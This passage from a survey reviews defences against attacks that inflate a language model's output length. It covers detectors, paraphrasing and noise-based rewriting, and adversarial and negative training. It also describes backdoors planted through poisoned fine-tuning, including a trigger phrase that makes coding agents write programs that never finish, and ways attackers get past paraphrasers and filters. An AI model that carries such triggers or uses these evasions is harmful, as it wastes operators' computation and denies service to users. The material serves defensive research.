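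In one example, an attack on a positive review changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". The classifier then labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored the two original words, and the classifier returned to 99.9% confidence that the review was positive. FGWS detected the attack from the drop of about 56 percentage points in confidence in the negative label.

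FGWS did best on IMDb reviews, where it detected 92.0% of the examples from one attack, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. Mozes and colleagues had also used that attack to tune the detector. Against two stronger attacks on the same data, detection fell to 81.5% and 76.4%. Results were worse on SST-2, a set of much shorter review excerpts, where FGWS caught 57.0% to 74.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of unaltered texts.

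A false positive rate of about 10% is too high for most public services. When Mozes and colleagues tuned FGWS for rates of 1% and 5%, it caught 33.6% to 90.0% of attacks on IMDb and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the setting.

None of the attacks in these tests was designed to evade FGWS. An attacker who knew about it could avoid replacements that were rarer than the original words. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks substantially less effective because it left fewer words to choose from. A detector may therefore reduce the damage even if an attacker can evade it.

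FGWS would need a new measure to screen for DGSlow, even though an attack that changes at most five words seems like a natural target for it. FGWS compares a classifier's confidence on two versions of an input, but a dialogue model gives an open-ended reply instead of a label with a confidence score. Generating replies to both versions and comparing their lengths would waste the computation that the screen was supposed to save.

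### Training a detector on length-inflating inputs

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on examples of the attack. Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMEffiChecker*, which extends NMTSloth, their 2022 work on translation systems. Their attack changes one to three tokens and can be hard to notice. In one case, adding a single letter to a German word increased the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

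Feng and colleagues' detector uses the model's internal representation of the input, the numbers the model computes from the text before writing an answer. They expected these numbers to differ between normal inputs and those that require excessive computation, even when the two looked alike to a person. They trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between two groups, to tell the two kinds of input apart. The service can then stop a suspicious request early, but only after the model has processed the input.

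The tests covered nine open models, most of them translation systems. Accuracy was between 94.5% and 100% on inputs from the black-box attack, and at least 97.5% on inputs that mixed edits to characters, words and sentence structure. The lowest accuracy on white-box inputs was about 84%.

These are the strongest published results for a screen built specifically for length inflation, but accuracy doesn't determine the false positive rate. If half the test inputs were attacks, 98% accuracy would be compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0 to 4%. The test attacks also came from the same tool as the training attacks, and that tool wasn't designed to evade the detector. The results therefore measure performance against an attacker who keeps using a method the operator already has examples of.

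Feng and colleagues note that ordinary typos can resemble their one-character edits. A dialogue service would need a detector that could distinguish typos that inflate the reply from those that don't. Even a correct alarm might inconvenience an honest user who made such a typo, so asking the user to check the message would make more sense than blocking the account.

*Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes a more recent detector for "recurrent generation", in which a model keeps repeating itself. This can happen without an attacker, so the detector is also useful for ordinary faults, but it is designed to catch repetition, not long replies in general.

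### Asking another model to judge the request

A language model can check requests for signs of an attack other than odd wording. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), which introduced the attack of that name, GPT-4o reads each request and labels it normal or malicious, with a reason and a confidence score. It is instructed to treat impossible constraints, infinite loops and gibberish as malicious, but to accept legitimate mathematics, code and puzzles even when they need complex reasoning. In principle, it can catch a fluent puzzle that has no solution, which a perplexity filter would pass.

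The paper combines this judge with a perplexity filter and flags a request if either one does. The combination catches everything either screen would catch alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests and the filter 1%, the combined rate would be between 2% and 3%, depending on how many of those requests both flagged.

A judge with these instructions has no clear reason to refuse a sensible request for an exhaustive list, although *BenchOverflow* shows that such requests can also produce extremely long replies. Adding "asks for a long answer" to the list of malicious signs would catch these requests, but it would also flag many honest users who want a long answer.

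The judge also uses much more computation than a perplexity score because it has to generate text. Suppose each verdict takes 50 tokens and the judge uses as much computation per token as the main model. If it catches 90% of attacks and each one would have added about 3,700 tokens, it saves more computation than it uses only when attacks make up more than 1.5% of requests. A smaller judge or a one-word verdict would lower that threshold. An operator might also accept a net increase in computation to keep the service available, or use the judge only on requests that a lighter filter flags.

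## The case for rewriting requests before the model reads them

*Input rewriting* changes every request before the model reads it. Unlike screening, it doesn't require identifying which requests are hostile. The operator can correct the text, paraphrase it, split it into different tokens or add random noise.

A message found by an automated search, such as GCG or Engorgio, may work only as an exact sequence of tokens. Honest requests depend less on their exact wording. For example, "How do I poach an egg?" and "What is the best way to poach an egg?" should get much the same answer. A rewrite that keeps the meaning should therefore break the attack and still give honest users a normal reply. Rewriting a harmless message is also a less serious mistake than blocking it with a filter, because the user still gets an answer.

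Researchers have tested rewriting against OverThink, AutoDoS and GCG-DoS, but the most detailed experiments concern jailbreaks, a related problem. Those results are indirect evidence, because a defence that restores refusals won't necessarily return replies to their normal length.

### Cleaning characters and correcting spelling

Computers store each character as a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same on screen. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes four ways to exploit this: invisible characters, lookalike letters, control characters that reverse the display order, and backspaces that hide text. A person sees an ordinary message while the model receives different tokens. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could use. In tests for *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), text messages containing invisible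 and lookalike characters arrived with those characters intact and looked normal on both Android and iOS.

A cleaner deletes the invisible and control characters, then replaces each lookalike with a standard letter, using a table published by the Unicode Consortium. This takes almost no computation. But careless rules damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to stop certain letters from joining, and a rule that turns every Cyrillic lookalike into a Latin letter would garble Russian.

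Misspellings need a different tool, such as the small word-recognition model that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed in front of a classifier in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. For each word, the model records the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, so "beuatiful" gets the same representation as "beautiful". It then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. If the word is outside its vocabulary, a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary takes over.

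The classifier was BERT, an older language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Changing one well-chosen character per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the recogniser raised it to 75%.

A more accurate corrector did not always give more protection. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also measured *sensitivity*,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{u(s)}{n}\right]$$

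where $n$ is the number of misspelled versions of a sentence $s$ and $u(s)$ is the number of distinct inputs that the classifier receives after correction. If ten misspellings all produce the same corrected text, the ratio is 0.1 and the attacker has only one input to work with. If they produce ten different texts, the ratio is 1 and the attacker can try each of them. A corrector that makes varied mistakes can therefore protect less than one that makes more mistakes but repeats the same ones.

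A spelling corrector might undo the one-letter edits that LLMEffiChecker uses to slow translation systems, but it has little to fix in a DGSlow message, which contains real words and no new grammatical errors. DGSlow's messages also work on models they weren't made for. Li and colleagues found that, in emotional conversations, messages made for one model drew replies averaging 19 to 26 tokens from the other two, compared with 14 to 15 for the original messages. An attack that works on several models probably doesn't depend on one exact sequence of tokens, so the argument for rewriting is weaker here.

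### Paraphrasing the request

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used GCG to find 20-token suffixes that made two chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, comply with harmful requests, and tried the same suffixes on a third model, Alpaca. They then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each request in at most 100 tokens, and the target model read only the paraphrase. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

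| Model | With suffix, no defence | With suffix, paraphrased | No suffix, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. Of the 74 attacks that had succeeded on Vicuna, 5 still worked after paraphrasing. Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without a suffix, so paraphrasing could restore few refusals. Alpaca's attack success rate fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. Such refusals are unlikely to help against length inflation, since a request for a long reply is usually harmless in content.

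Paraphrasing also worsened answers to harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspect that such errors caused part of the loss.

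They therefore recommend paraphrasing only suspicious requests. Their perplexity filters caught almost every GCG prompt, but the basic version also flagged 6% of benign AlpacaEval instructions, and the windowed version flagged 9%. Refusing that many benign requests would be untenable. If the system instead paraphrased the 9%, and paraphrasing lowered quality by 10% on each, the average loss across all benign requests would be only about 0.9%. But a fluent attack that passed the filter would reach the model without being paraphrased.

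Jain and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the paraphraser. The attacker first finds a prompt that works on the target model, then finds a second text that makes the paraphraser output that prompt. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, they found a text that made Llama 2 reproduce all ten tokens of an adversarial prompt. Finding that text required the paraphraser's weights, and they expect the attack to be harder without them.

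The perplexity filter did somewhat better. When the search also favoured low perplexity, nearly all attacks could pass the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Lowering perplexity further made the attack ineffective.

A paraphraser also adds delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is finished. At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token paraphrase takes two seconds. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) also warns that the second model may need defending. This matters particularly for length inflation, because an inflating message could make the paraphraser run on too. Limiting the paraphrase to 100 tokens would contain the damage, but it would also cut off any legitimate message that needs more space.

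### Splitting the text differently

Re-splitting changes how text is divided into tokens without changing the words. Many tokenisers build tokens by merging pairs of characters or word pieces that often occur together. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of those merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues expected this to disrupt attacks that rely on particular tokens but keep honest text readable to the model, because training data already contains many misspelled and broken words.

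Re-splitting the request into different tokens worked much less well than paraphrasing it. Skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges gave the best results on Vicuna and Guanaco, but the attack still succeeded 52% of the time on both, down from 79% and 95%. The defence didn't help on a third model, Falcon. AlpacaEval scores fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Re-splitting also made Vicuna answer more harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix, raising the rate from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues think safety training may not carry over well to text split in unusual ways.

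To imitate an attacker who knows about the defence, the team built suffixes from single characters separated by spaces, which leave the tokeniser almost nothing to split. Against the defence, these suffixes succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, 50% on Guanaco and 81% on Falcon. The original suffixes did about as well or better, at 52%, 52% and 78%. This is a fairly weak test, because the team developed the new suffixes without the defence in place.

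### Random noise and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, add random noise to several copies of a message and compare the replies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the message and randomly change a percentage $q$ of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have an automatic judge label each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. Take a majority vote, then return a randomly chosen reply from the winning side.

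In symbols, the vote is

$$V = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{JB}(R_j) > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $R_j$ is the reply to copy $j$ and $\text{JB}(R_j)$ is 1 if the judge considers it jailbroken and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attack needs 20 exact characters and the noise changes each one with probability 0.1. The attack survives in a single copy with probability $s = 0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. With five copies, it wins the vote if it survives in at least three:

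$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}s^j(1-s)^{5-j} \approx 0.015$$

The vote has reduced the attack's chance of success from 12% to 1.5%.

This depends heavily on how fragile the attack is. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *k-unstable* if it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change, so the attack in the example has $k = 1$. If the same attack still worked with up to four characters changed, it would succeed on a single copy 96% of the time and in the vote 99.9% of the time. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, whether or not it is safe. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), a follow-up, starts from the same definition. A suffix built on repetition, like LoopLLM's, might still work after several changes because the remaining repetitions preserve the pattern.

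GCG suffixes proved very fragile to small character changes. Without a defence, they succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Replacing random characters in more than six copies of each prompt brought both rates below 1%. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against an approximation of the defended system, but these were no more effective than the ordinary ones.

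They then compared several defences against GCG and against PAIR, an attack that produces fluent jailbreaks. The figures are average success rates across Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Defence | GCG (garbled suffix) | PAIR (fluent text) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 53.0% |
| Delete words not in a dictionary | 3.8% | 53.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.8% | 21.3% |

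Deleting unknown words stopped most garbled attacks and had no effect on fluent ones. SmoothLLM did better than the other defences on PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded about a fifth of the time.

Noise can also destroy the meaning of an honest message. With SmoothLLM's random replacements at $q = 5\%$, Llama 2's score on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, fell from 33.8% to between 22.8% and 24.8%, about what it would get by guessing among the four options. Robey and colleagues describe SmoothLLM's scores on the quiz as close to those of the undefended model, which is hard to reconcile with this drop. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises character noise for this trade-off between protection and performance. It still uses several copies and a vote, but changes the copies in ways that preserve the meaning.

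### Adapting the vote to length

A vote on whether the model complied or refused does not measure length, so the operator would need a new test. The operator could count a reply as inflated if it passes 1,000 tokens, sort the replies into inflated and normal, and return one from the larger group. An honest request for a long report would still get one, because most of its copies would produce long replies.

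The larger problem is that generating five replies can take up to five times as much computation. Suppose a normal reply has 400 tokens, an inflated reply has 4,096, and the attack survives in each copy with probability 0.12. If every copy runs to the end, the average total under attack is

$$5 \times (0.12 \times 4096 + 0.88 \times 400) \approx 4{,}200$$

The user nearly always gets a normal reply, but the server generates slightly more tokens than it would with no defence. Each legitimate request also uses 2,000 tokens instead of 400.

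The operator could cancel the remaining copies once three have finished. An attack would then use about 2,200 tokens on average, but a legitimate request would still use 2,000. This would save computation only if attacks made up more than about 45% of requests.

Robey and colleagues' timings understate the extra work. With random replacements, Vicuna took 3.66 seconds to process two copies and 4.21 seconds to process ten, because the hardware ran the copies in parallel. On a busy server, the extra copies would use capacity needed for other users.

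Using a single noisy copy with no vote would take much less computation. It would average about 840 tokens under attack and add no generation for ordinary requests. But the answers would probably be less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without a defence, 64.3% with 20 copies and 55.1% with two.

Robey and colleagues also propose a variant that preserves quality by using the noisy copies only for the vote. The system answers the original message unless every copy draws a jailbroken reply. The reported success rates for GCG were no higher than 2%, though it is hard to see why, because an attack that fails on the copies would lead the system to answer the unaltered attack. For length inflation, answering the original message would generate the long reply that the defence is meant to prevent.

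### When the meaning demands a long reply

A faithful paraphrase of a request takes as much work to answer as the original. If an AutoDoS message contains a long list of questions to be answered in detail, so will its paraphrase, and correcting the spelling or splitting the words differently won't shorten the list. Voting increases the load because the model answers several copies of the request. If each of five copies draws an 8,192-token reply, the server generates about 41,000 tokens.

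A paraphraser could shorten the list of questions, but it would have to judge which ones the user needed answered. That brings back the problem of telling hostile requests from honest ones, which rewriting was supposed to avoid.

Rewriting only the user's message doesn't remove the decoy puzzle in an OverThink attack, because the puzzle sits in a web page or file. Paraphrasing a 5,000-token page means generating roughly 5,000 tokens, more than the 3,610 reasoning tokens that GPT-5 used under attack on one set of factual questions. The puzzle might also survive paraphrasing, which is meant to preserve the meaning of the text.

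Gu and colleagues make the same distinction between pixel noise in images and attacks that work through the meaning of a query. Cleaning the image can undo the first kind. In one experiment they describe, several attacks made an object detector report between 152 and 300 objects in a picture, and an off-the-shelf image cleaner brought the count back to its normal 5. Those attacks were not designed to get past the cleaner, however, and in another study, attacks adapted to the defence defeated all twelve image-preprocessing methods tested. Gu and colleagues consider such cleaning untested against attacks carried in prompts.

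### Conversations that depend on exact words

Some honest requests depend on exact wording, such as requests to proofread a sentence, translate a pun, explain an error message or check a contract clause. A paraphrase can replace the words the user is asking about, and a spelling corrector can fix the mistake the user wanted to discuss. Code is especially vulnerable because changing one character can stop it from running. An operator could exempt quoted text and code from rewriting, but an attacker could then put hostile text there.

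A message in a dialogue can depend on earlier turns, so the paraphraser needs the conversation history as well as the newest message. Without that history, "No, the second one" makes no sense. Losing a small detail can also change the length of the reply. For example, if a paraphrase drops "in one sentence", an honest user may get several paragraphs.

The operator must also decide which version of a request to keep in the conversation history. If it keeps the original, the model will read the attack on the next turn. Keeping only the rewrite avoids this, but if the user later asks the model to repeat exactly what they said, the model will quote the rewrite instead.

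## The case for training the model to resist

Advocates of training want to remove the need for screens and rewriters between the user and the model. If a model answers a message altered by an attack as it would answer the original, nobody has to identify hostile messages, and no legitimate request gets blocked or reworded. The developer does the training once, and afterwards the model runs at its usual speed. The protection can also cover text the user didn't write, such as a decoy puzzle in a web page, because it is in the model rather than in a filter on the user's message.

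The usual method is *adversarial training*, which the DGSlow paper suggested but did not try. Developers attack their own model, pair each attacked input with the reply they want, and train the model on those pairs.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right output a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each input. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define this worst-case loss for image classifiers. Adapted to dialogue, the training problem is

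$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ is an honest message, $y$ is the reply the developer wants, $A(x)$ is the set of altered messages that the attacker may use, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attacker's task is the maximum inside the brackets, and the developer's is the minimum outside them. The wanted reply includes its end-of-sequence token, so the training should teach the model when to stop as well as what to say.

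For images, $A(x)$ contains every picture within a small distance of the original. Text is discrete, so the developer has to choose a list of permitted edits instead, such as up to five synonym swaps. The model isn't trained on edits outside that list.

Finding the maximum takes the most computation. In a message of 20 words with ten possible synonyms for each, there are about 1.6 billion ways to change up to five words. With an image, the developer can use the gradient to adjust every pixel at once, but with text the gradient is only a guide to which words to try, and the developer has to run the model on each candidate.

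*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) describes a typical search for a message that draws a particular reply. At each position in the message, the search uses the gradient to shortlist 100 words and tries them all. It sweeps through the message up to five times, and it runs from five different random starting messages. A ten-word message can therefore take 25,000 evaluations. The developer has to repeat the search as training proceeds, because a message that drew the reply earlier may no longer do so.

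The search is harder still without the model's weights. In *Chat as Expected*, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to write messages that would make a chatbot use a chosen word. To judge each word of a draft, they completed the message several times and looked at the chatbot's responses, which could take 125 trial messages per round for a five-word draft. With offensive target words, the method averaged about 39 rounds and succeeded 30% of the time. A developer has the weights and can do better, but these figures give a sense of how hard it is to search over words.

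Training against length attacks takes even more computation, because measuring a reply's length requires generating it, whereas He and Glass's search only has to score one fixed, short reply. If all 25,000 candidates drew 4,096-token replies, a single search would generate about 100 million tokens. A developer could reduce the computation by using the probability of the end-of-sequence token as a guide, as Engorgio does, but the model would then learn to resist attacks that lower that probability directly, and might still be vulnerable to one that starts a loop.

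### Models that react too much or too little

In an early paper on dialogue, *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) altered messages by fixed rules instead of searching, then trained models on the results. They looked for two opposite faults. An over-sensitive model changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. An over-stable model gives the same answer when the meaning has changed, for example because someone has added "not".

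Their main test used technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. One F1 score measured how well the technical verbs in the model's reply matched those in the human reply, and another did the same for technical nouns. A model called VHRED scored 5.94 out of 100 on verbs when the messages were unaltered. The table shows its verb scores after each kind of edit that should not change the reply.

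| Edit to the message | Ordinary training, edited messages | Adversarial training, edited messages | Adversarial training, unedited messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | 6.10 | 6.47 | 6.42 |
| Drop common words | 5.49 | 6.23 | 6.29 |
| Replace words or phrases with paraphrases | 5.38 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| Paraphrase the whole message | 4.25 | 5.89 | 6.11 |
| Add grammar errors | 5.60 | 5.93 | 6.05 |

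Training repaired nearly all the damage without making ordinary replies worse. Training on all five edits together raised the score on unedited messages to 6.74. In 100 comparisons with the original model, human judges preferred the reply from the model trained this way 49% of the time and the original's 28%. Training on single edits gave less consistent results. The judges slightly preferred the original model to the one trained on word and phrase paraphrases, by 41% to 37%.

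Over-stability needed a different kind of training, because the developer wants the old reply to become less likely after the edit. Niu and Bansal added the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; M + \log P(y \mid x') - \log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

where $x'$ is now a message with a changed meaning and $M$ is 0.1. The penalty disappears once the reply $y$ is about 10% more probable after the original message than after the altered one. Before this training, adding "not" to messages made no significant difference to VHRED's scores. Afterwards the verb score on the negated messages fell from 6.06 to 5.01, which was the intended result, since the old reply no longer fitted.

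Another of their experiments shows how a model can seem robust for a bad reason. Two copies of a model called DynoNet each held a private list and had to chat to find the one entry the lists shared. They succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of list items with random words, the rate was 95%, because the model had been ignoring almost everything its partner wrote. Similarly, a model that gives everyone three sentences resists length inflation perfectly but is useless to a person who needs a report.

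The gain in ordinary quality is encouraging, but this was a mild form of adversarial training. Niu and Bansal trained the model on whatever edit the recipe produced, rather than on the worst edit, which the formula calls for. They then tested it on the same kinds of edits, and they scored the content of the replies but not their length. The study is therefore stronger evidence for training against typos and paraphrases than for training against an opponent.

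Changing how the model splits text also helped. When VHRED read and wrote pieces of words instead of whole words, grammar errors no longer lowered its scores significantly, even without adversarial training. Modern language models already split text this way, so some of the weaknesses in the table may have shrunk for reasons unrelated to security.

### Lowering the probability of unwanted replies

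He and Glass taught models what not to write. They drew up a list of 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for messages that would make a chatbot likely to produce each one. Whenever the search succeeded, they adjusted the weights to make that sentence less probable after that message. They call this *negative training*. Each adjustment also included an ordinary example, so that the model would keep its general ability:

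$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{bad}}) + \alpha \lambda \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{good}})$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ weights the ordinary example. Negative training only pushes the model away from the bad reply to $x_{\text{bad}}$, whereas adversarial training would show it a better one.

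A search counted as a hit if the model gave the hostile sentence a per-word probability at least as high as that of a typical real reply. The hit rates below are for a second list of 500 sentences, which He and Glass kept out of training. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts real replies, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Hits before | Hits after | Hits after, with paraphrases in training | Perplexity before | Perplexity after, with paraphrases |
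|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support chats | 12.6% | 2% | 0% | 59.5 | 62.1 |
| Switchboard phone calls | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 42.8 | 43.5 |
| OpenSubtitles film dialogue | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6% | 70.8 | 74.1 |

This is stronger evidence than Niu and Bansal's, because He and Glass ran new searches against the retrained models and so showed that the models hadn't just memorised a set of hostile messages. Adding 2,000 paraphrases of the training sentences extended the protection further. He and Glass describe the loss of ordinary quality as small or absent, which is fair for Switchboard but less so for OpenSubtitles, where perplexity rose by 10% in the version without paraphrases.

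They also used negative training to discourage stock replies such as "I don't know". On Switchboard, the most common reply's share of all replies fell from 37.4% to 9.8%. Four judges rated 300 pairs of replies per dataset and preferred the retrained models' replies on all three datasets, although the margin on OpenSubtitles was only about 11 replies, which could be chance. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) later objected in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* that this kind of training misses rare stock replies and introduces rare, meaningless replies.

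Negative training also had a side effect that matters more here than any of these scores: the models began to produce long, ungrammatical sentences. Every bad example ended with the end-of-sequence token, so the training had repeatedly penalised the model for stopping. He and Glass cut the penalty on that token to a tenth of its normal strength, because removing the penalty entirely made replies extremely short. Training unrelated to length had accidentally produced a weak form of output-length inflation, and the fix depended on setting the right penalty for one token.

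### Training for length itself

A developer could adapt either method to length. Adversarial training would pair each inflating message with a reply of normal length, and negative training would use the inflated reply as the bad example. A reply cut off by the output limit would contain no end-of-sequence token, so the accident that He and Glass describe would not recur. But it would contain thousands of common words. He and Glass found that negative training can make frequent words too improbable everywhere, so they had to exempt words such as "you" and "are" from the penalty.

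Reasoning models offer a more direct route, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates an answer and receives a score. A simple score that favours short reasoning is

$$R = C - \lambda N$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, a correct answer earns 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0.5 after 5,000. The model learns to stop checking once more checking is unlikely to change the answer. If the price is too high, it also learns to give up on hard problems, and it may become easier to manipulate in other ways if longer reasoning had been helping it to resist.

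Shorter reasoning on honest questions saves money, but it isn't evidence of resistance to attack, because the training lowers an average over ordinary questions while an attacker looks for the exceptions. The amplification factor can also mislead, since it can rise when the model is no more vulnerable. OverThink multiplied GPT-5's reasoning by 6.4 on one set of questions. If training halved the honest token count and left the count under attack unchanged, that factor would double, even though the service would be cheaper to run and no more exposed. The relevant comparison is between token counts under the same attack before and after training.

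To make this kind of training adversarial, the developer would include documents with decoy puzzles and reward the model for answering the user's question without solving them. The training data would also need examples in which the user wants a puzzle in the document solved, because otherwise the model might learn to skip those puzzles too.

### Early exits that close under training

*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of adversarial training on a related attack, which slows down early-exit text classifiers. These models have small extra classifiers after each layer. If the extra classifiers are confident enough, the model answers and skips the remaining layers, so easy inputs take less computation. The attack, WAFFLE, swaps words until every early classifier is unsure, which forces the input through all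 12 layers.

They then trained PABEE, a model that exits when several classifiers in a row agree, with attacked text making up 20% of each batch. The tasks were RTE, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, deciding whether a film review is positive. The savings score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more inputs exit early. Arrows show the change from ordinary to attacked text.

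| Training and exit rule | RTE accuracy | RTE savings | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, six must agree | 79% → 57% | 0.24 → 0.09 | 93% → 50% | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| On slowdown attacks, six must agree | 78% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.04 | 92% → 61% | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| On slowdown attacks, two must agree | 53% → 53% | 0.65 → 0.65 | 90% → 57% | 0.05 → 0.04 |

With the normal exit rule, training preserved accuracy on ordinary text but eliminated the computational savings from exiting early. The attack could no longer slow the model down because the model was already slow on every input. Coalson and colleagues then loosened the exit rule. On SST-2, the model still hardly ever exited early. On RTE, it exited very early but got only 53% right, little better than chance.

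Asking ChatGPT to fix the attacked sentences worked better than training. In a test on 50 examples from another task, using a different early-exit model, it moved the average exit from layer 11.5 to layer 7.5 and raised accuracy from 54% to 66%. That undoes the attack, but calling a far larger model to save a few layers of a small one defeats the purpose of exiting early.

These results apply only partly to dialogue. A classifier can't compute past its last layer, so the attack can do little more than cancel the saving from stopping early, whereas an inflated reply can take ten times the normal computation. A classifier also makes only a few decisions about stopping, while a dialogue model makes one at every token and can learn from complete replies of the right length. The measurement problem still applies, because a dialogue model could achieve an amplification factor of 1, which would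 look like complete success, by writing 4,000 tokens in reply to everything.

### One bad example in ten

Training can also remove any limit a model has on output length. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models directly for very long outputs, such as a word repeated thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, and the average reply stayed under 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that the models had learned this limit from fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model on example requests and replies. A model whose fine-tuning examples include no 10,000-token replies rarely writes one.

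To test the idea, they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on nine normal examples and one with a long repetitive reply. The longer that reply was, the longer the model's outputs became on similar requests for repetition. When the planted reply was the maximum length, outputs on those requests averaged 16,384 tokens, the most the model could generate, compared with 489 after fine-tuning on ten normal examples. The attack cost less than a dollar.

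An operator who tested the poisoned model on normal conversations would have found nothing wrong. On a standard set of instructions, GPT-4 gave both the poisoned and unpoisoned models 9.4 out of 10, and the average reply was slightly shorter after poisoning, at 316 tokens instead of 321.

The learned limit is less firm than Gao and colleagues' account implies. AutoDoS reached the same length on GPT models through wording alone. Fine-tuning examples seem to limit replies to simple requests for length, but they don't cap every reply. The phrase "a single poisoned sample" also needs context, since that sample made up a tenth of a tiny dataset and the model saw it five times. A planted article or block of source code had much less effect than repetition.

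Checking the data would catch this version, because a training reply with 16,000 tokens of repetition stands out. An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the model can be subtler. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of a dataset with examples that contained an innocuous phrase and directly trained the model not to stop after it. When the phrase appeared, Llama 2 7B's average reply length rose from 135 to 16,384 tokens. Without the phrase, replies averaged 133 tokens and kept their quality. Merely deleting the end-of-sequence token from the planted examples had almost no effect on any of the three Llama models.

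The same approach worked on coding agents. In 100% of tests with the trigger phrase, poisoned agents wrote a program that never finishes, while their success on normal tasks barely changed. The program can be a few lines long, so the agent would waste computing time without producing an unusually long reply.

Gu and colleagues treat poisoned training data as another way to reach the same weak points that a hostile message exploits. Poisoned data is a particular problem for a defence based on training, because the defence exists only in the model's weights, which anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards can change. If ten examples are enough to undo GPT-4o's tendency to end its responses, undoing resistance that the developer added by training might not take many more.

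### Planted triggers that override a request for brevity

A planted trigger can lengthen replies without making them endless. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made models write a good, long summary when the user had asked for a short one. They altered 2% of the training examples that requested brevity, adding a neutral phrase to the request and replacing the short summary with a longer one. The attacker only needs to contribute training data, and a check for strange or repetitive text would miss the planted replies because each one is a reasonable summary.

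The experiments covered four open models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. A language model that graded the summaries rated the long ones no less faithful to the source than the short ones. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' short summaries were within about 12% of the normal length.

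Costs would rise by a smaller factor than output length. The short legal summaries in the training data averaged 30 tokens and the source texts 1,108. If the model's own summaries were about as short, a sevenfold increase in length would add 180 tokens. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's models typically charge five times as much for output as for input. At that ratio, the cost of the request would rise by about 70%. That could matter to a company that summarises documents all day, but it wouldn't overload a server.

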